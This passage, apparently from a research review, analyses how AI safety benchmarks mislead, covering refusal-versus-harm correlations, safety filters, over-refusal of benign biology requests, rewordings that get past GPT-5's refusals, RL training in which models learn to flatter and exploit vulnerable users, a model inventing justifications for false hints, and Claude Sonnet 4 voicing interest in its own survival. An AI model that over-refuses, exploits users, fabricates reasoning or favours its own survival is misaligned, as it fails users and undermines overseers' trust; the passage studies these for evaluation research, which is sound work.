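The capability explanation is plausible, but removing the five strictest models does not test it. The remaining models are about as unequal in ability as before, with valid rates from 0.6% to 86.2%. The removal also narrows the range of the proxy and discards the models in which refusals most clearly worked, whose average harm rate was 0.34%, compared with 15.93% for the rest. The change from −0.05 to +0.47 therefore shows that the link depends on how strict the models are, but it doesn't show what the link is among models of equal ability.

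The positive link also depends on a few models. Among the 23 models that refused less than 10% of requests, the correlation was +0.31, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15).

The figure of +0.82 measures the correlation between capability and harm at a given refusal rate. Testing the pooling explanation instead requires the correlation between refusal and harm at a given level of capability. The paper's appendix on refusals does not report this correlation, but one can calculate it from the published rates. With the valid rate held fixed, it is about +0.10 for all 32 models and about +0.35 for the 27.

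The valid rate is a poor measure of capability for this purpose, though. Refusals lower it because a refused request cannot produce a valid answer. Claude Opus 4.6, which refused everything, would count as having no capability. The valid rate is also an upper limit on the harm rate, since only a valid answer can count as harmful. Some of the +0.82 therefore follows from the definitions, although the researchers rightly point out that many models' harm rates are well below the limit.

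A fairer measure is the share of *answered* requests that get a valid answer. When this share is held fixed, the correlation between refusal and harm among the 27 models falls to about +0.07, with a margin of error from roughly −0.3 to +0.45. Differences in capability can account for nearly all of the +0.47 correlation. But the correlation does not become negative, whereas it was negative within each pair of invented models.

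One reason may be that even the better measure is crude. DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.6 and GPT-5.2 all give valid answers to between 86% and 87% of the requests they accept. They refuse 0.3%, 13.3% and 42.3% of requests, respectively, and their harm rates are 18.4%, 21.6% and 24.1%. Harm still rises with refusal among these three because models that give answers of valid form equally often can differ greatly in how dangerous those answers are.

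### One model behind different filters

Comparing a model with itself is a better way to hold capability fixed. The same paper does this when it tests defences, although the researchers do not use the results to explain the correlation. They placed several filters in front of three of the models. Each filter is a separate classifier that rejects requests before they reach the model, so the model's own abilities stay the same.

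| Filter | Gemini 3 Flash: refused | Harm | GPT-OSS-120B: refused | Harm | Llama 3.1 8B: refused | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | 50.7% | 2.7% | 43.3% | 0.2% | 6.3% |
| ShieldGemma | 28.2% | 40.3% | 25.2% | 32.6% | 24.7% | 5.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 85.1% | 7.4% | 84.2% | 6.8% | 84.2% | 0.2% |
| BERT-large | 97.5% | 0.6% | 97.5% | 0.6% | 97.5% | 0.0% |
| BioSafe-Guard | 98.9% | 0.5% | 98.9% | 0.5% | 98.9% | 0.0% |

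For every model, harm falls as refusals rise, until harm reaches zero. But Gemini 3 Flash filtered by ShieldGemma refuses far more than an unfiltered Llama 3.1 8B and does over six times as much harm. The pooling view predicts this pattern of a negative link within each model and large differences in the level of harm between models.

Filters change only the refusal rate, but other defences can also change how often the model's answers are harmful. Given a general instruction to be safe instead of a filter, Gemini 3 Flash refused only 12.5% of requests, but its overall harm rate fell from 50.7% to 28.1%. Most of that improvement came from the answers it still gave, whose harm rate fell from 54% to 32%, a change that the refusal rate doesn't measure.

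A further test shows that a high refusal rate can conceal considerable ability. GPT-5 refused 97.5% of the original requests. When the researchers reworded 50 of them in four ways, its harm rate reached 52.0% under one of the rewordings, and the smaller GPT-5 Mini reached 58.0%. GPT-5 did more harm under every rewording than three models that had refused far fewer of the original requests. Claude Opus 4.6's harm rate stayed at zero. With only 50 requests, the exact figures are uncertain (the interval for GPT-5 runs from 38.5% to 65.2%), but the rise is far too large to be noise.

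### Refusing the right requests

A refusal rate also depends on which requests a model refuses. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 sets of three biological research requests. Within each set, the task stays the same and only the level of risk changes, from benign to borderline to dual-use (usable for harm as well as research). Each of 19 models received every request five times.

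They scored the models with *Youden's J*, the rate of correct alarms minus the rate of false ones. Here, it is the refusal rate on dual-use requests minus the rate on benign ones. A model that refuses every dual-use request and no benign one scores 1, and a model that refuses both kinds equally often scores 0.

| Model | All requests refused | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
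| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100.0% | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.0% | 32.9% | 100.0% | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.00 |

Weidener and colleagues conclude that refusal rates misrank models, but their figures support this only for strict models. Across all 19 models, the rank correlation between overall refusal rate and J works out at +0.78, because models that refuse almost nothing also fail to distinguish between levels of risk. The correlation is +0.94 among the twelve most permissive models and about −0.77 among the seven strictest.

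This is a true reversal, but capability is not needed to explain it. Once a model refuses nearly all dual-use requests, any further refusals must be of benign ones. Across successive versions of Claude Opus from 4.5 to 4.7, dual-use refusals stayed at 100% while benign refusals more than doubled, so J fell by about two thirds. Seven models, four of them from one company, are a small sample for a correlation, but the arithmetic here makes any other result unlikely.

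However, J counts refusals of benign requests as faults, and such refusals hinder researchers rather than endanger the public, so J is not a measure of harm. On harm alone, Opus 4.7 is no worse than Opus 4.5.

J also depends on the choice of risky requests. Weidener and colleagues recalculated it after replacing the dual-use requests with 15 that any careful model should refuse. Nemotron 3 Super's score rose from 0.06 to 0.89, while GPT-5.4 Mini's fell from 0.38 to 0.06. Recognising an obvious danger and noticing a subtle difference in risk seem to be separate skills.

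Refusals can also come from outside the model. Of the refusals from Anthropic's models, 99.8% were classified as references to safety policy. Weidener and colleagues suggest that this may reflect a fixed policy or filter, and they treat the refusal rate as a property of the whole service. A company can then raise the rate quickly without changing the model, as with the filters in the audit.

### Safe models that refuse harmless questions

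Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026), in *SSP-Bench*, tested 24 models on newly generated questions that the models could not have memorised. Models with higher safety scores on harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of +0.84. Claude 3.5 responded safely to 99.3% of the harmful requests but answered only 67.8% of the harmless ones, while Gemini 3 answered every harmless question but responded safely to 55.5% of the harmful requests.

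A high safety score may therefore reflect a general tendency to refuse requests, but it does not have to. GPT-5 scored 96.9% on safety and still answered 92.8% of the harmless questions. The BioSafe-Guard filter in the biological audit did even better on its narrow subject, refusing 98.9% of the misuse requests and only 1.0% of 300 harmless ones, for a J of 0.98.

The results also complicate the capability explanation, which requires more capable models to refuse more. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the safety score fell from 93.8% for the smallest model (1 billion parameters) to 85.5% for the largest (27 billion). Deniz and colleagues attribute the decline to responses that add an ethical disclaimer and then comply in full. If more capable models generally refused less and did more harm, pooling would make refusals look *more* protective than they are. So one has to check whether the more capable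 models in a given sample refuse more or less.

### When fewer refusals are the aim

A low refusal rate has also become harder to interpret since OpenAI changed its training. Its earlier models learned to comply with a request or refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a method OpenAI used to train GPT-5, based on the safety of the answer rather than the user's apparent intent. The model learns to be as helpful as it can within the safety rules. For instance, it may answer a doubtful request in general terms and leave out the details that would make the answer dangerous.

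Where this works, it lowers the rate of harm when a model complies, and it may lower the refusal rate too. A new model could then refuse less than its predecessor and also do less harm. Anyone who pooled old and new models would find that the models that refuse more also do more harm, even if all the models were equally able.

RefusalBench shows that counting refusals can hide large differences between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 17.0% of the dual-use requests and answered 16.2% in full. It gave partial answers to another 64.3%, adding caveats and leaving out some of the substance. Qwen3 Next 80B refused 8.9% and answered 72.8% in full. The gap between the two models was 8.1 percentage points in refusals but 56.6 points in full answers. It is unclear whether the partial answers are safer, because a hedged answer may still contain the dangerous part, and Weidener and colleagues did not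 measure harm.

A model can refuse less often without giving safer answers. GPT-5 still refused nearly all of the audit's original requests, so the new method had not made it more willing to help with plain misuse. Its successor, GPT-5.2, refused fewer than half, and 41.8% of the answers it did give counted as harmful.

### Safety scores that follow capability

Before these audits, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked in *Safetywashing* how far common safety benchmarks measure a model's general capability. They gave each model a capability score, which was a weighted sum of its standardised results on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning. They chose the weights to spread the models as widely as possible (the first principal component). For the 26 chat models, the score captured about 71% of the variation in the twelve tests. They then computed the rank correlation between this score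 and each safety benchmark, reversing benchmarks where necessary so that higher always meant safer.

| Benchmark | What a high safety score requires | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | +0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | +0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | +0.79 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get round safety training | −0.31 |
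| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −0.88 |

Scores on about half of the benchmarks rose strongly with capability. Ren and colleagues warned that a developer could train a bigger model, watch these scores improve and present the result as progress on safety, which they called "safetywashing". Scores on WMDP fell strongly with capability, but this follows almost by definition, because a model scores well on it by getting questions about hazardous subjects wrong.

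If more capable models do more harm overall, pooling pushes the link between a score and harm in the direction of the score's correlation with capability. ETHICS scores rise with capability, so high scores would seem to go with more harm. Scores for resisting sycophancy fall with capability, so high scores would seem to go with less harm than they really do. These are predictions, because Ren and colleagues compared benchmarks with capability but not with harm.

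One of their examples is the Brier score, a common way to assess calibration. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it assigns a 70% probability to its answer. The score is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the actual outcomes, so it mixes calibration with accuracy. Across chat models, its correlation with accuracy was 0.955, compared with 0.201 for a measure of calibration error alone. The Brier score is reasonable for comparing two calibration methods on the same model, but it can mislead between models, where it mostly reflects which one is more accurate.

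Ren and colleagues recommended that every new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability. They doubted that researchers could be relied on to hold the model constant, because researchers in earlier fields had adopted such norms and then gradually stopped following them. They preferred benchmarks designed to remove the effect of capability. However, a real safety property may improve with capability, and such a benchmark would miss that gain. They replied that researchers should spend their effort on problems that will not go away as models grow.

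More recent studies have made the same kind of check, with mixed results. The biological audit reports the correlation between capability and harm and uses it to explain an unexpected sign. In SSP-Bench, larger Gemma 3 models were less safe, consistent with the negative sign for jailbreaks in 2024, but the Qwen 3.5 models scored 98% to 99% at every size. A sign measured on 2024 models therefore may not hold for 2026 models.

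### Averages over tests and questions

Researchers can pool tests as well as models. Deniz and colleagues compared their new safety test with a leaderboard that averages nine older ones. They used Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For the nine-test average, τ was −0.02, so the leaderboard seemed useless for predicting rankings on the new test.

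Seven of the nine tests check whether a model refuses harmful requests, and τ for their average was +0.67. The other two run the model's output through a classifier that looks for harmful language, and τ for these was −0.12. Deniz and colleagues conclude that opposite signs cancelled out, but the negative sign is doubtful. With so few models, −0.12 is indistinguishable from zero, and when the researchers split their new questions into two sets, τ for the classifier tests was 0.00 in one and +0.04 in the other. It is safer to conclude that the classifier tests measure something else, and that averaging them with the refusal tests hid a useful signal.

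The combined results of the fairness study *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* similarly hid a growth in some kinds of bias. The study trained three models to show less gender bias and then tested them with multiple-choice questions. Half of the questions give too little information for an answer, so the right choice is "unknown", while the other half contain the answer. All the losses in accuracy came from the questions where "unknown" was right. The loss on physical appearance was significant in all three models, but those on sexual orientation and disability were significant only in Llama 3.1 8B.

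Averaging hides harm here, but this could not have been a full reversal. Each model answered the same questions before and after training, half of each type, so the change in the total is the average of the changes on the two types. For Llama 3.1 8B, average gains of 3.68 and 11.43 points give a total gain of 7.56. If accuracy on physical appearance had fallen on both types of question, its total would have fallen too.

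## The view that the same model property helps in one setting and harms in another

On this view, a safety measure's link to the real outcome has opposite signs in different settings, even for the same models. Pooling, by contrast, can reverse the link without changing it within any of the combined groups. A model that reads its users well, for instance, may give better advice to people who want the truth and worse advice to people who want an excuse. If so, holding capability fixed will not recover a single correct sign, because the sign depends on the setting.

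Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, report the best evidence for this view. They trained the same 11 chat models in three settings. Larger models became less exploitative than smaller ones in one setting and more exploitative in the other two.

### One training method, three settings

The models came from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Yi families and had 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. During training, a model received a message from a simulated user and wrote five replies. A second language model predicted how satisfied the user would be with each reply, from 1 to 10. Reinforcement learning used these predictions as the reward. Each run covered 600 messages, and the researchers repeated every run with three random seeds.

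The proxy is predicted satisfaction, and the outcome is whether the reply serves the user. The two roughly agree for half of the users, because these users are open to advice or want a balanced answer. The other half, whom Eshuijs and colleagues call *gameable*, prefer replies that do not serve them. The model is never given the user's type explicitly, but it can infer it from clues.

| Setting | The model's role | What a gameable user wants | The clue |
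|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Therapy chatbot | Support for a bad habit they already have | Notes on the user's character |
| Advice | Helpful, friendly chatbot | Encouragement to start a harmful habit | A tone that seeks approval |
| Politics | Helpful, honest assistant | Agreement with their politics | A tone that shows fixed views |

One user in the therapy setting is a marketing manager who drinks to cope with work and, according to the notes on her, follows advice from authority figures without question. In the advice setting, a 23-year-old who hopes to work in fashion asks whether to take up smoking to stay thin. One model called the idea smart and urged the user to go for it.

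A separate judge, GPT-4.1-mini, rated each reply from 1 to 10 on how strongly it encouraged the harmful behaviour or took the user's political side. To score a model, the researchers subtracted the average rating for other users from the average for gameable users, and took the largest gap during training. This measures how much a model singles out the people it can exploit. A model that encouraged everyone equally to drink would score zero, so a model with a low score may still be harmful.

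The judge seems adequate. Three researchers rated 150 replies without knowing which model wrote them, and the judge's rankings correlated with theirs (ρ = 0.83) about as well as their rankings correlated with one another (0.82).

### Larger models did less harm in one setting and more in two

The first two numeric columns below give the rank correlation between model size and the harm score, before and after training. The third gives the rank correlation between model size and the highest reward a model reached. The last gives the share of the variation in reward for replies to gameable users that the judge's harm rating accounts for.

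| Setting | Size and harm, before | Size and harm, after | Size and reward | Reward explained by harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | −0.54 | −0.84 | +0.36 | 5% |
| Advice | −0.49 | +0.81 | +0.69 | 29% |
| Politics | −0.43 | +0.72 | +0.72 | 65% |

Replacing size with a score for general capability gives the same signs after training (−0.63, +0.90 and +0.76).

Before training, all three correlations are negative, though none is clearly different from zero. A developer who tested the untrained models would therefore have had no warning that the larger ones would end up worse in two of the settings. Individual models were just as hard to predict. At the start of training in the therapy setting, the Qwen models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all treated both kinds of user alike. The 4-billion-parameter model kept doing so for the first half of training, then changed sharply and ended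 up more exploitative than the two smallest Qwen models.

Size alone does not explain the protection in the therapy setting. Eshuijs and colleagues also trained two models of about 7 billion parameters that had not been through instruction and safety training. Both became about as exploitative as the smallest chat models, while chat models of the same size showed little or no exploitation. The sample is small, but the result suggests that larger models were safer because their safety training held up better.

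### Turning one setting into another

The therapy and advice settings are similar enough that the researchers could turn the advice setting into the therapy setting by making three changes, each added to the last.

The researchers first told the model that it was a therapist, which alone removed the positive correlation between size and harm. Next they added notes that described gameable users as vulnerable and easily led. The correlation moved slightly towards the negative value of the therapy setting, but it varied so much that they call the effect unreliable. Finally, they drew the messages of both kinds of user from the same pool, so that the model could identify gameable users only from the notes and no longer from their tone. The correlations then came close to those in the therapy setting.

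Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that larger models respond better when given an explicit reason for care, such as a therapist's role or a note that the user is vulnerable. Larger models are also better at detecting from a user's tone that flattery will please them. Both depend on using context well, which can protect users in one setting and harm them in another.

The experiment supports this explanation but does not fully establish it. The researchers never removed the differences in tone while keeping the general chatbot role, so the therapist role may not have been necessary. The first change also rewrote the instructions of the model that predicts satisfaction, which may have changed which replies earned a reward. Users in the therapy setting already have a bad habit, while those in the advice setting are only considering one. The experiment rules out this simpler explanation for the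 change of sign, because the researchers used advice messages throughout.

Another possible explanation, compatible with theirs and closer to Goodhart's law, is that larger models are just better at finding whatever earns a reward. They tended to reach higher rewards in all three settings. If so, they will do more harm where harmful replies earn more, and less where harmless replies earn just as much. In the politics setting, pleasing a gameable user is nearly the same as taking that user's side, since the harm rating accounts for 65% of the variation in reward. In the therapy setting it accounts for only 5%, and a reply could earn a higher reward just by asking the user a question. However, these percentages describe the replies that the models happened to write. Eshuijs and colleagues warn that the low figure for therapy may mean that the replies were safer, not that harmful ones would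 have earned less.

### A safety benchmark with two signs

Eshuijs and colleagues also tested whether seven safety benchmarks could predict which models would become exploitative, using scores from the *Safetywashing* study. One benchmark, DiscrimEval, measures discrimination in models' decisions about people, and a higher score means a safer model. Higher scores went with less harm in the therapy setting (−0.64) but more harm in the politics setting (+0.65) and perhaps in the advice setting (+0.57).

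This is the kind of reversal at issue, but the evidence for it is weak. With 11 models, correlations of −0.64 and +0.65 each have a p-value of about 0.03. The researchers reported 54 correlations, covering nine measures and two outcomes in each of three settings. Even if none of the links were real, two or three of the 54 would pass the usual 5% threshold on average. Neither DiscrimEval result would be significant after a standard correction for that many tests.

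DiscrimEval's three correlations also follow the same pattern as those for size, so the benchmark may only be a proxy for size. If DiscrimEval scores had a rank correlation of +0.75 with size, holding size fixed would reduce the three correlations to about −0.03, −0.10 and +0.24, leaving little to explain.

The benchmark for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or their interests) gave a stronger result. Models that scored as less sycophantic did much less harm in the advice setting (a correlation of −0.87). In the therapy setting the correlation was +0.31, which could easily be chance. This makes sense if the benchmark measures a tendency to work out what someone wants to hear, which is how a model exploits users in the advice setting.

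### How secure the reversal is

The researchers recalculated the correlations for size, capability and the sycophancy benchmark with one model left out at a time, but did not do this for DiscrimEval. For size, the correlation stayed between −0.94 and −0.82 in the therapy setting and between +0.60 and +0.82 in the advice setting, so neither result depends on a single model.

In the politics setting, the same check gave correlations from +0.12 to +0.56, which Eshuijs and colleagues take as a reason for caution. The range is also a sign of an error. Correlations with one model left out must average close to the correlation for all the models, which is +0.72, but every value in the range is well below that. The range and the full correlation therefore cannot come from the same data. The mismatch is worse for the sycophancy benchmark, where the full correlation is −0.57 and the range is −0.03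 to +0.44. The politics result deserves less weight until someone explains the mismatch.

The reversal doesn't depend on it, since the correlations for therapy and advice have opposite signs on their own. If we treat the 11 models as a random sample, the usual approximation gives 95% intervals of about −0.96 to −0.48 for therapy and +0.41 to +0.95 for advice. These intervals are somewhat too narrow because models from the same family are not independent, but both are far from zero.

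Eshuijs and colleagues acknowledge that it is unknown whether the reversal holds for the most capable models. The largest of their 11 models had 14 billion parameters, and all of them date from 2024 or earlier. The study also used only one training algorithm and simulated users. When the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 predict user satisfaction instead, its ranking of the replies agreed only moderately with the original ranking (ρ = 0.57). A frontier model is probably better both at recognising a vulnerable user and at understanding that it should protect one, but results from small models cannot show which ability would matter more.

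### Whether larger models flatter more

Researchers studied the link between model size and sycophancy before they studied this kind of training. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez and colleagues gave models a short biography of a user and then asked for an opinion. Larger models more often gave the opinion that the user would be expected to hold. The largest, with 52 billion parameters, did so more than 90% of the time on questions about philosophy and language research. The result became a standard example of a fault that grows with scale.

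Later results conflict, partly because researchers use "sycophancy" to mean different things. Two studies of vision-language models, which take images as well as text, found opposite trends.

Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *SycoPhantasy*, asked six small models to rate how well portraits of fantasy characters matched their written descriptions. They counted a rating as sycophantic if it was at least 70 out of 100 but the model's explanation mentioned less than 30% of the described details, weighted by how distinctive each one was. The share of sycophantic ratings fell from 22.3% for the smallest model (450 million parameters) to 6.0% for one with 7 billion, and its correlation with the logarithm of model size was −0.96. Much of that correlation comes from the smallest model. Among the other five, which have 4 to 8 billion parameters, the correlation is about −0.71, which could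 be chance with so few models. The test also has no user whose opinion the model could echo, so it measures unsupported praise, which is a real fault in an automated judge but a different one from deferring to a user.

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Psychoanalytic Perspective on VLM Behaviour*, found that sycophancy mostly rose with model size. They asked models about photographs and offered only flawed answers to choose from. If a model chose one, they repeated the question and also asked whether it contained a mistake. They then did this again, telling the model not to be sycophantic. A model that saw no mistake either time showed "authority bias". One that admitted a mistake only after the instruction showed strong sycophancy, and one that admitted a mistake both times but still chose a flawed answer showed weak sycophancy.

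The figures for the Qwen2.5-VL family show what happens to these categories as models grow:

| Model size | Authority bias | Sycophancy, both kinds | Inconsistent | Avoided the flawed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 93.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 6.5% |
| 72 billion | 16.4% | 58.4% | 9.1% | 16.1% |

Each row adds up to 100%, so when authority bias falls sharply, another category must rise. The larger model chose flawed answers less often than the smaller one. It counts as far more sycophantic mainly because it noticed that something was wrong but still picked an answer when no correct option was available. Liu and colleagues treat this as a weak sign of sycophancy and say it may just be confusion. The trend also has exceptions. GPT-4o was less sycophantic than the smaller GPT-4o-mini (74% against 86%), and one LLaVA family showed authority bias more than 93% of the time at every size.

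### When a weak model looks honest

An experiment with school mathematics problems shows how a lack of ability can be mistaken for honesty. In *Internal Reasoning vs. External Control*, Chang (2026) added a false hint to each problem, in which the user claims to have solved it and gives a wrong number. A model counts as yielding if it gives that number as its final answer.

GPT-3.5 and the much stronger GPT-5.1 both had instructions to prefer their own checked result to a conflicting hint. On the 100 problems with the longest solutions, GPT-3.5 never yielded to the hint, while GPT-5.1 yielded on 8. However, GPT-3.5 got only 43 problems right, compared with 76 for GPT-5.1. None of GPT-3.5's 57 wrong answers was the hinted one.

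On a broader and easier set of 500 problems, GPT-3.5 yielded 24% to 32% of the time. This range is not directly comparable with the 0 out of 100 because it comes from a different procedure, in which a second model checked each answer and could send it back for another attempt. But Chang used the checking procedure on both sets, so those results can be compared fairly. The ranges below cover three choices of checking model.

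| Problems | GPT-3.5 yields | GPT-4o yields | GPT-5.1 yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 easier | 24.4–32.0% | 0.2–1.2% | 0.2–0.4% |
| 100 hardest | 0% | 0–1.0% | 3.0–4.0% |

The stronger model, GPT-5.1, is more honest than GPT-3.5 on easier problems but less honest on hard ones. Chang's explanation is that yielding to a false hint takes skill, because the model has to find a way to justify the wrong answer. In one problem about the number of stories that three children wrote, GPT-5.1 correctly calculated 360, but the hint was 396, so it invented a 10% bonus to make up the difference. GPT-3.5 did something similar on a simple problem about marbles, where it supposed that the boy had found an extra one. On a hard problem about interest rates, however, it gave a number that was neither the right answer nor the hint.

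A model's rate of yielding is therefore how often a hint can influence its answer, multiplied by how often the model yields in those cases. Suppose a hint can influence a weak model on 5% of hard problems, and the model yields on 80% of those. Its overall rate is 4%. If a hint can influence a strong model on every hard problem, but the model yields on only 8% of them, its overall rate is 8%. The weak model looks twice as honest, although it is ten times as likely to yield when a hint can influence its answer.

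This explanation is plausible, but Chang did not test it directly. When asked for an immediate answer, GPT-3.5 gave the hinted one on 68% of the easier problems. Copying a number takes no skill, so one might expect the model to rely on the user more, not less, when a problem is too hard. Giving both models *correct* hints on the hard problems would help test the explanation. If correct hints did not raise GPT-3.5's score, it would be fair to say that the model could not use them.

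The figures for hard problems are also less certain than those for easier ones. The difference between 0 and 8 out of 100 is unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.007), but the difference between 0 and 4 under the checking procedure could be (p ≈ 0.12). Chang ran each test only once. The results for easier problems have a different weakness. The paper also reports that checking brought GPT-3.5's rate down to 0.0% on the same 500 problems, which is hard to reconcile with 24% to 32%.

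### Giving in can raise accuracy

*Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (Chang, 2026) repeats the same hint results in its appendix, so the two papers count as one experiment on hints. The second paper's main tests are new, and one of them illustrates this section's view well. Models read short arguments about cause and effect and judged whether each was valid or flawed. The user then expressed doubt about the answer, right or wrong, and asked the model to think again.

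| Model | Right at first | Right at the end | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 61.8% | 87.2% | 100% | 20.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.8% | 84.5% | 64.9% | 12.7% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 98.0% | 61.5% | 33.3% | 37.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.7% | 27.3% | 100% | 75.2% |

GPT-3.5 started with the lowest accuracy and finished with the highest. With only two possible answers, changing a wrong answer always makes it right, so a model that is often wrong has a lot to gain from giving in. If a is the share of answers that are right at first, b the share of right answers that the model abandons and g the share of wrong answers that it corrects, accuracy changes by

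(1 − a)g − ab

For GPT-3.5 this is 0.382 × 1 − 0.618 × 0.207, a gain of about 25 percentage points. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet had responded to doubt with the same b and g, its accuracy would have fallen by about 17 points, because it had so few wrong answers to correct. The same readiness to reconsider that helps GPT-3.5 would therefore harm Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Curves that turn with scale

Researchers call it *inverse scaling* when larger models do worse at a task. In 2022 and 2023 a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, collected 11 such tasks. In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (2022), Wei, Kim and colleagues tested models with up to 540 billion parameters on these tasks. As size increased, performance fell and then recovered on six tasks, kept falling on four, and rose throughout on one.

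They suggested that a task can contain an easier, misleading task alongside the real one. The smallest models can do neither. Medium-sized models learn to do the misleading task, so their scores fall, and only the largest can ignore it and do the real one. Chang's explanation for the hints is similar. Models that are too weak to use a false hint aren't misled by it, and strong enough models reject it, so the models in between do worst. Harder problems would move that middle range towards stronger models. A study that covered only part of the range could therefore find a positive or a negative correlation, and either could be accurate for the models tested.

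Longer reasoning can also make a model worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema and colleagues built tasks on which accuracy fell as models reasoned for longer. Some were simple counting questions with irrelevant details added, and Claude models got more distracted by these details the longer they reasoned. OpenAI's reasoning models resisted the distractions but tended to apply a familiar solution to a problem that only looked familiar. Longer reasoning also led Claude Sonnet 4 to express more interest in its own survival. Because the tasks were built to expose such failures, the results can't be used to estimate how often longer reasoning does harm.

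### Size and the kind of request

Comparing models from one company removes some of the differences between developers, but the results on size are still mixed. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) gave 350 prompts that invite sycophancy to eight versions of Google's Gemini and scored the replies from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most sycophantic. In generation 2.5, the more capable Pro averaged 1.94 and the lighter Flash 1.71. In generation 3.0, the order reversed, with Pro at 1.46 and Flash at 1.53.

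How the generation 3.0 models rank also depends on what the user asks for. These averages include tests with added instructions to be truthful. Without those instructions, Flash averaged 2.08 and the whole generation 2.01, so the Pro versions did slightly better overall. But when users demanded praise for their intelligence or abilities, Flash did better, scoring 2.64 while the two Pro versions scored 3.19 and 3.29. A company choosing between them would want to know which kind of request its customers make.

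The models' overall averages differ only slightly, and the judge had a possible conflict of interest. Keough scored the replies with Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, which was also one of the models tested and received the lowest average. A check with an outside judge found no clear sign of favouritism, but it compared too few replies to rule it out. Instructions had a much larger effect. A short instruction to put truth before agreement cut the average score on demands for praise from 3.27 to 1.28, which is more than the gap between the best and worst of the eight models on those prompts.

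Companies also train against sycophancy directly, which makes it harder to see how model size affects it. OpenAI used a sycophancy score as a training signal for GPT-5. The model's system card (2025), the safety report released with it, lists a much lower rate of sycophancy than for GPT-4o. GPT-5 is also more capable, but the lower rate doesn't show that capability reduced sycophancy.

### When agreement is the right answer

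Some of the conflict between these studies would remain even if they all tested the same models, because agreeing with a user is often correct. In Chang's tests on the easier problems, GPT-5.1 accepted every correct hint and 11.4% of the false ones. A measure that only counted agreement would score both as faults.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, by first judging whether the user's claim deserves agreement. They count only *inappropriate agreement*, in which the model fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting. They used this distinction to re-examine three sets of human ratings that developers can use to train models. In all three, people preferred the more agreeable of two replies slightly more often than the other, but often for good reason, since many of the users' claims were valid.

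For false claims about morals and relationships, whether raters preferred the more agreeable reply depended on who was rating and how. On Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the reply they like better, the more agreeable reply won more often than it lost, by 23.4 percentage points. In Community Alignment, which collects ratings from people in five countries to capture a range of values, it lost more often than it won, by 2.3 points. The second figure is small, but the contrast suggests that training on Chatbot Arena votes could encourage agreeable replies to such claims, while training on Community Alignment ratings would not.

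What a model knows about the user also affects how often it agrees inappropriately. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models the same questions with and without a profile of the person asking. Placing a matching profile directly before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. Earlier conversation also raised the rate, even when it was with a different user, while a long stretch of neutral analytical text lowered it slightly.

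## The view that many reported reversals are statistical accidents

A correlation computed from a dozen models can easily have the wrong sign by chance. A sceptic can therefore doubt whether some reported reversals need explaining, since they might not appear in the next batch of models. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) saw this happen in their own data in *Safety, or Just Capability?*.

The evaluation covered up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four safety benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. R-Judge tests whether a model can tell safe from unsafe records of what agents did. AgentHarm tests whether a model carries out harmful multi-step tasks when asked. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in material it reads, an attack called prompt injection.

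With 18 models, the ability to recognise harmless records in R-Judge had almost no correlation with safety on AgentHarm (ρ = +0.02). The first seven models had seemed to show a trade-off, with models better at recognising harmless records being less safe on AgentHarm (ρ = −0.64). One could easily explain such a trade-off, since a suspicious model might refuse harmful tasks and also raise false alarms.

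### How little seven models can show

A standard approximation, due to the statistician Ronald Fisher, gives the range of true correlations that are compatible with an observed one. It converts the correlation r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n models. For r = −0.64, z is −0.76. With seven models the standard error is 0.5, so the 95% interval for z runs from −1.74 to +0.22. Converted back, the interval for the correlation is −0.94 to +0.22. The seven models were compatible with a nearly perfect trade-off, with no link, and with a weak link in the opposite direction. (For rank correlations, the true interval is slightly wider.)

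The same method shows how the uncertainty shrinks as the number of models grows:

| Number of models | 95% interval around an observed correlation of zero | Chance of a correlation of 0.5 or more in size when there is no link |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | −0.75 to +0.75 | 25% |
| 11 | −0.60 to +0.60 | 12% |
| 18 | −0.47 to +0.47 | 3% |
| 40 | −0.31 to +0.31 | 0.1% |

Wang and colleagues checked this by drawing random sets of seven from their 18 models. A quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, as the table predicts.

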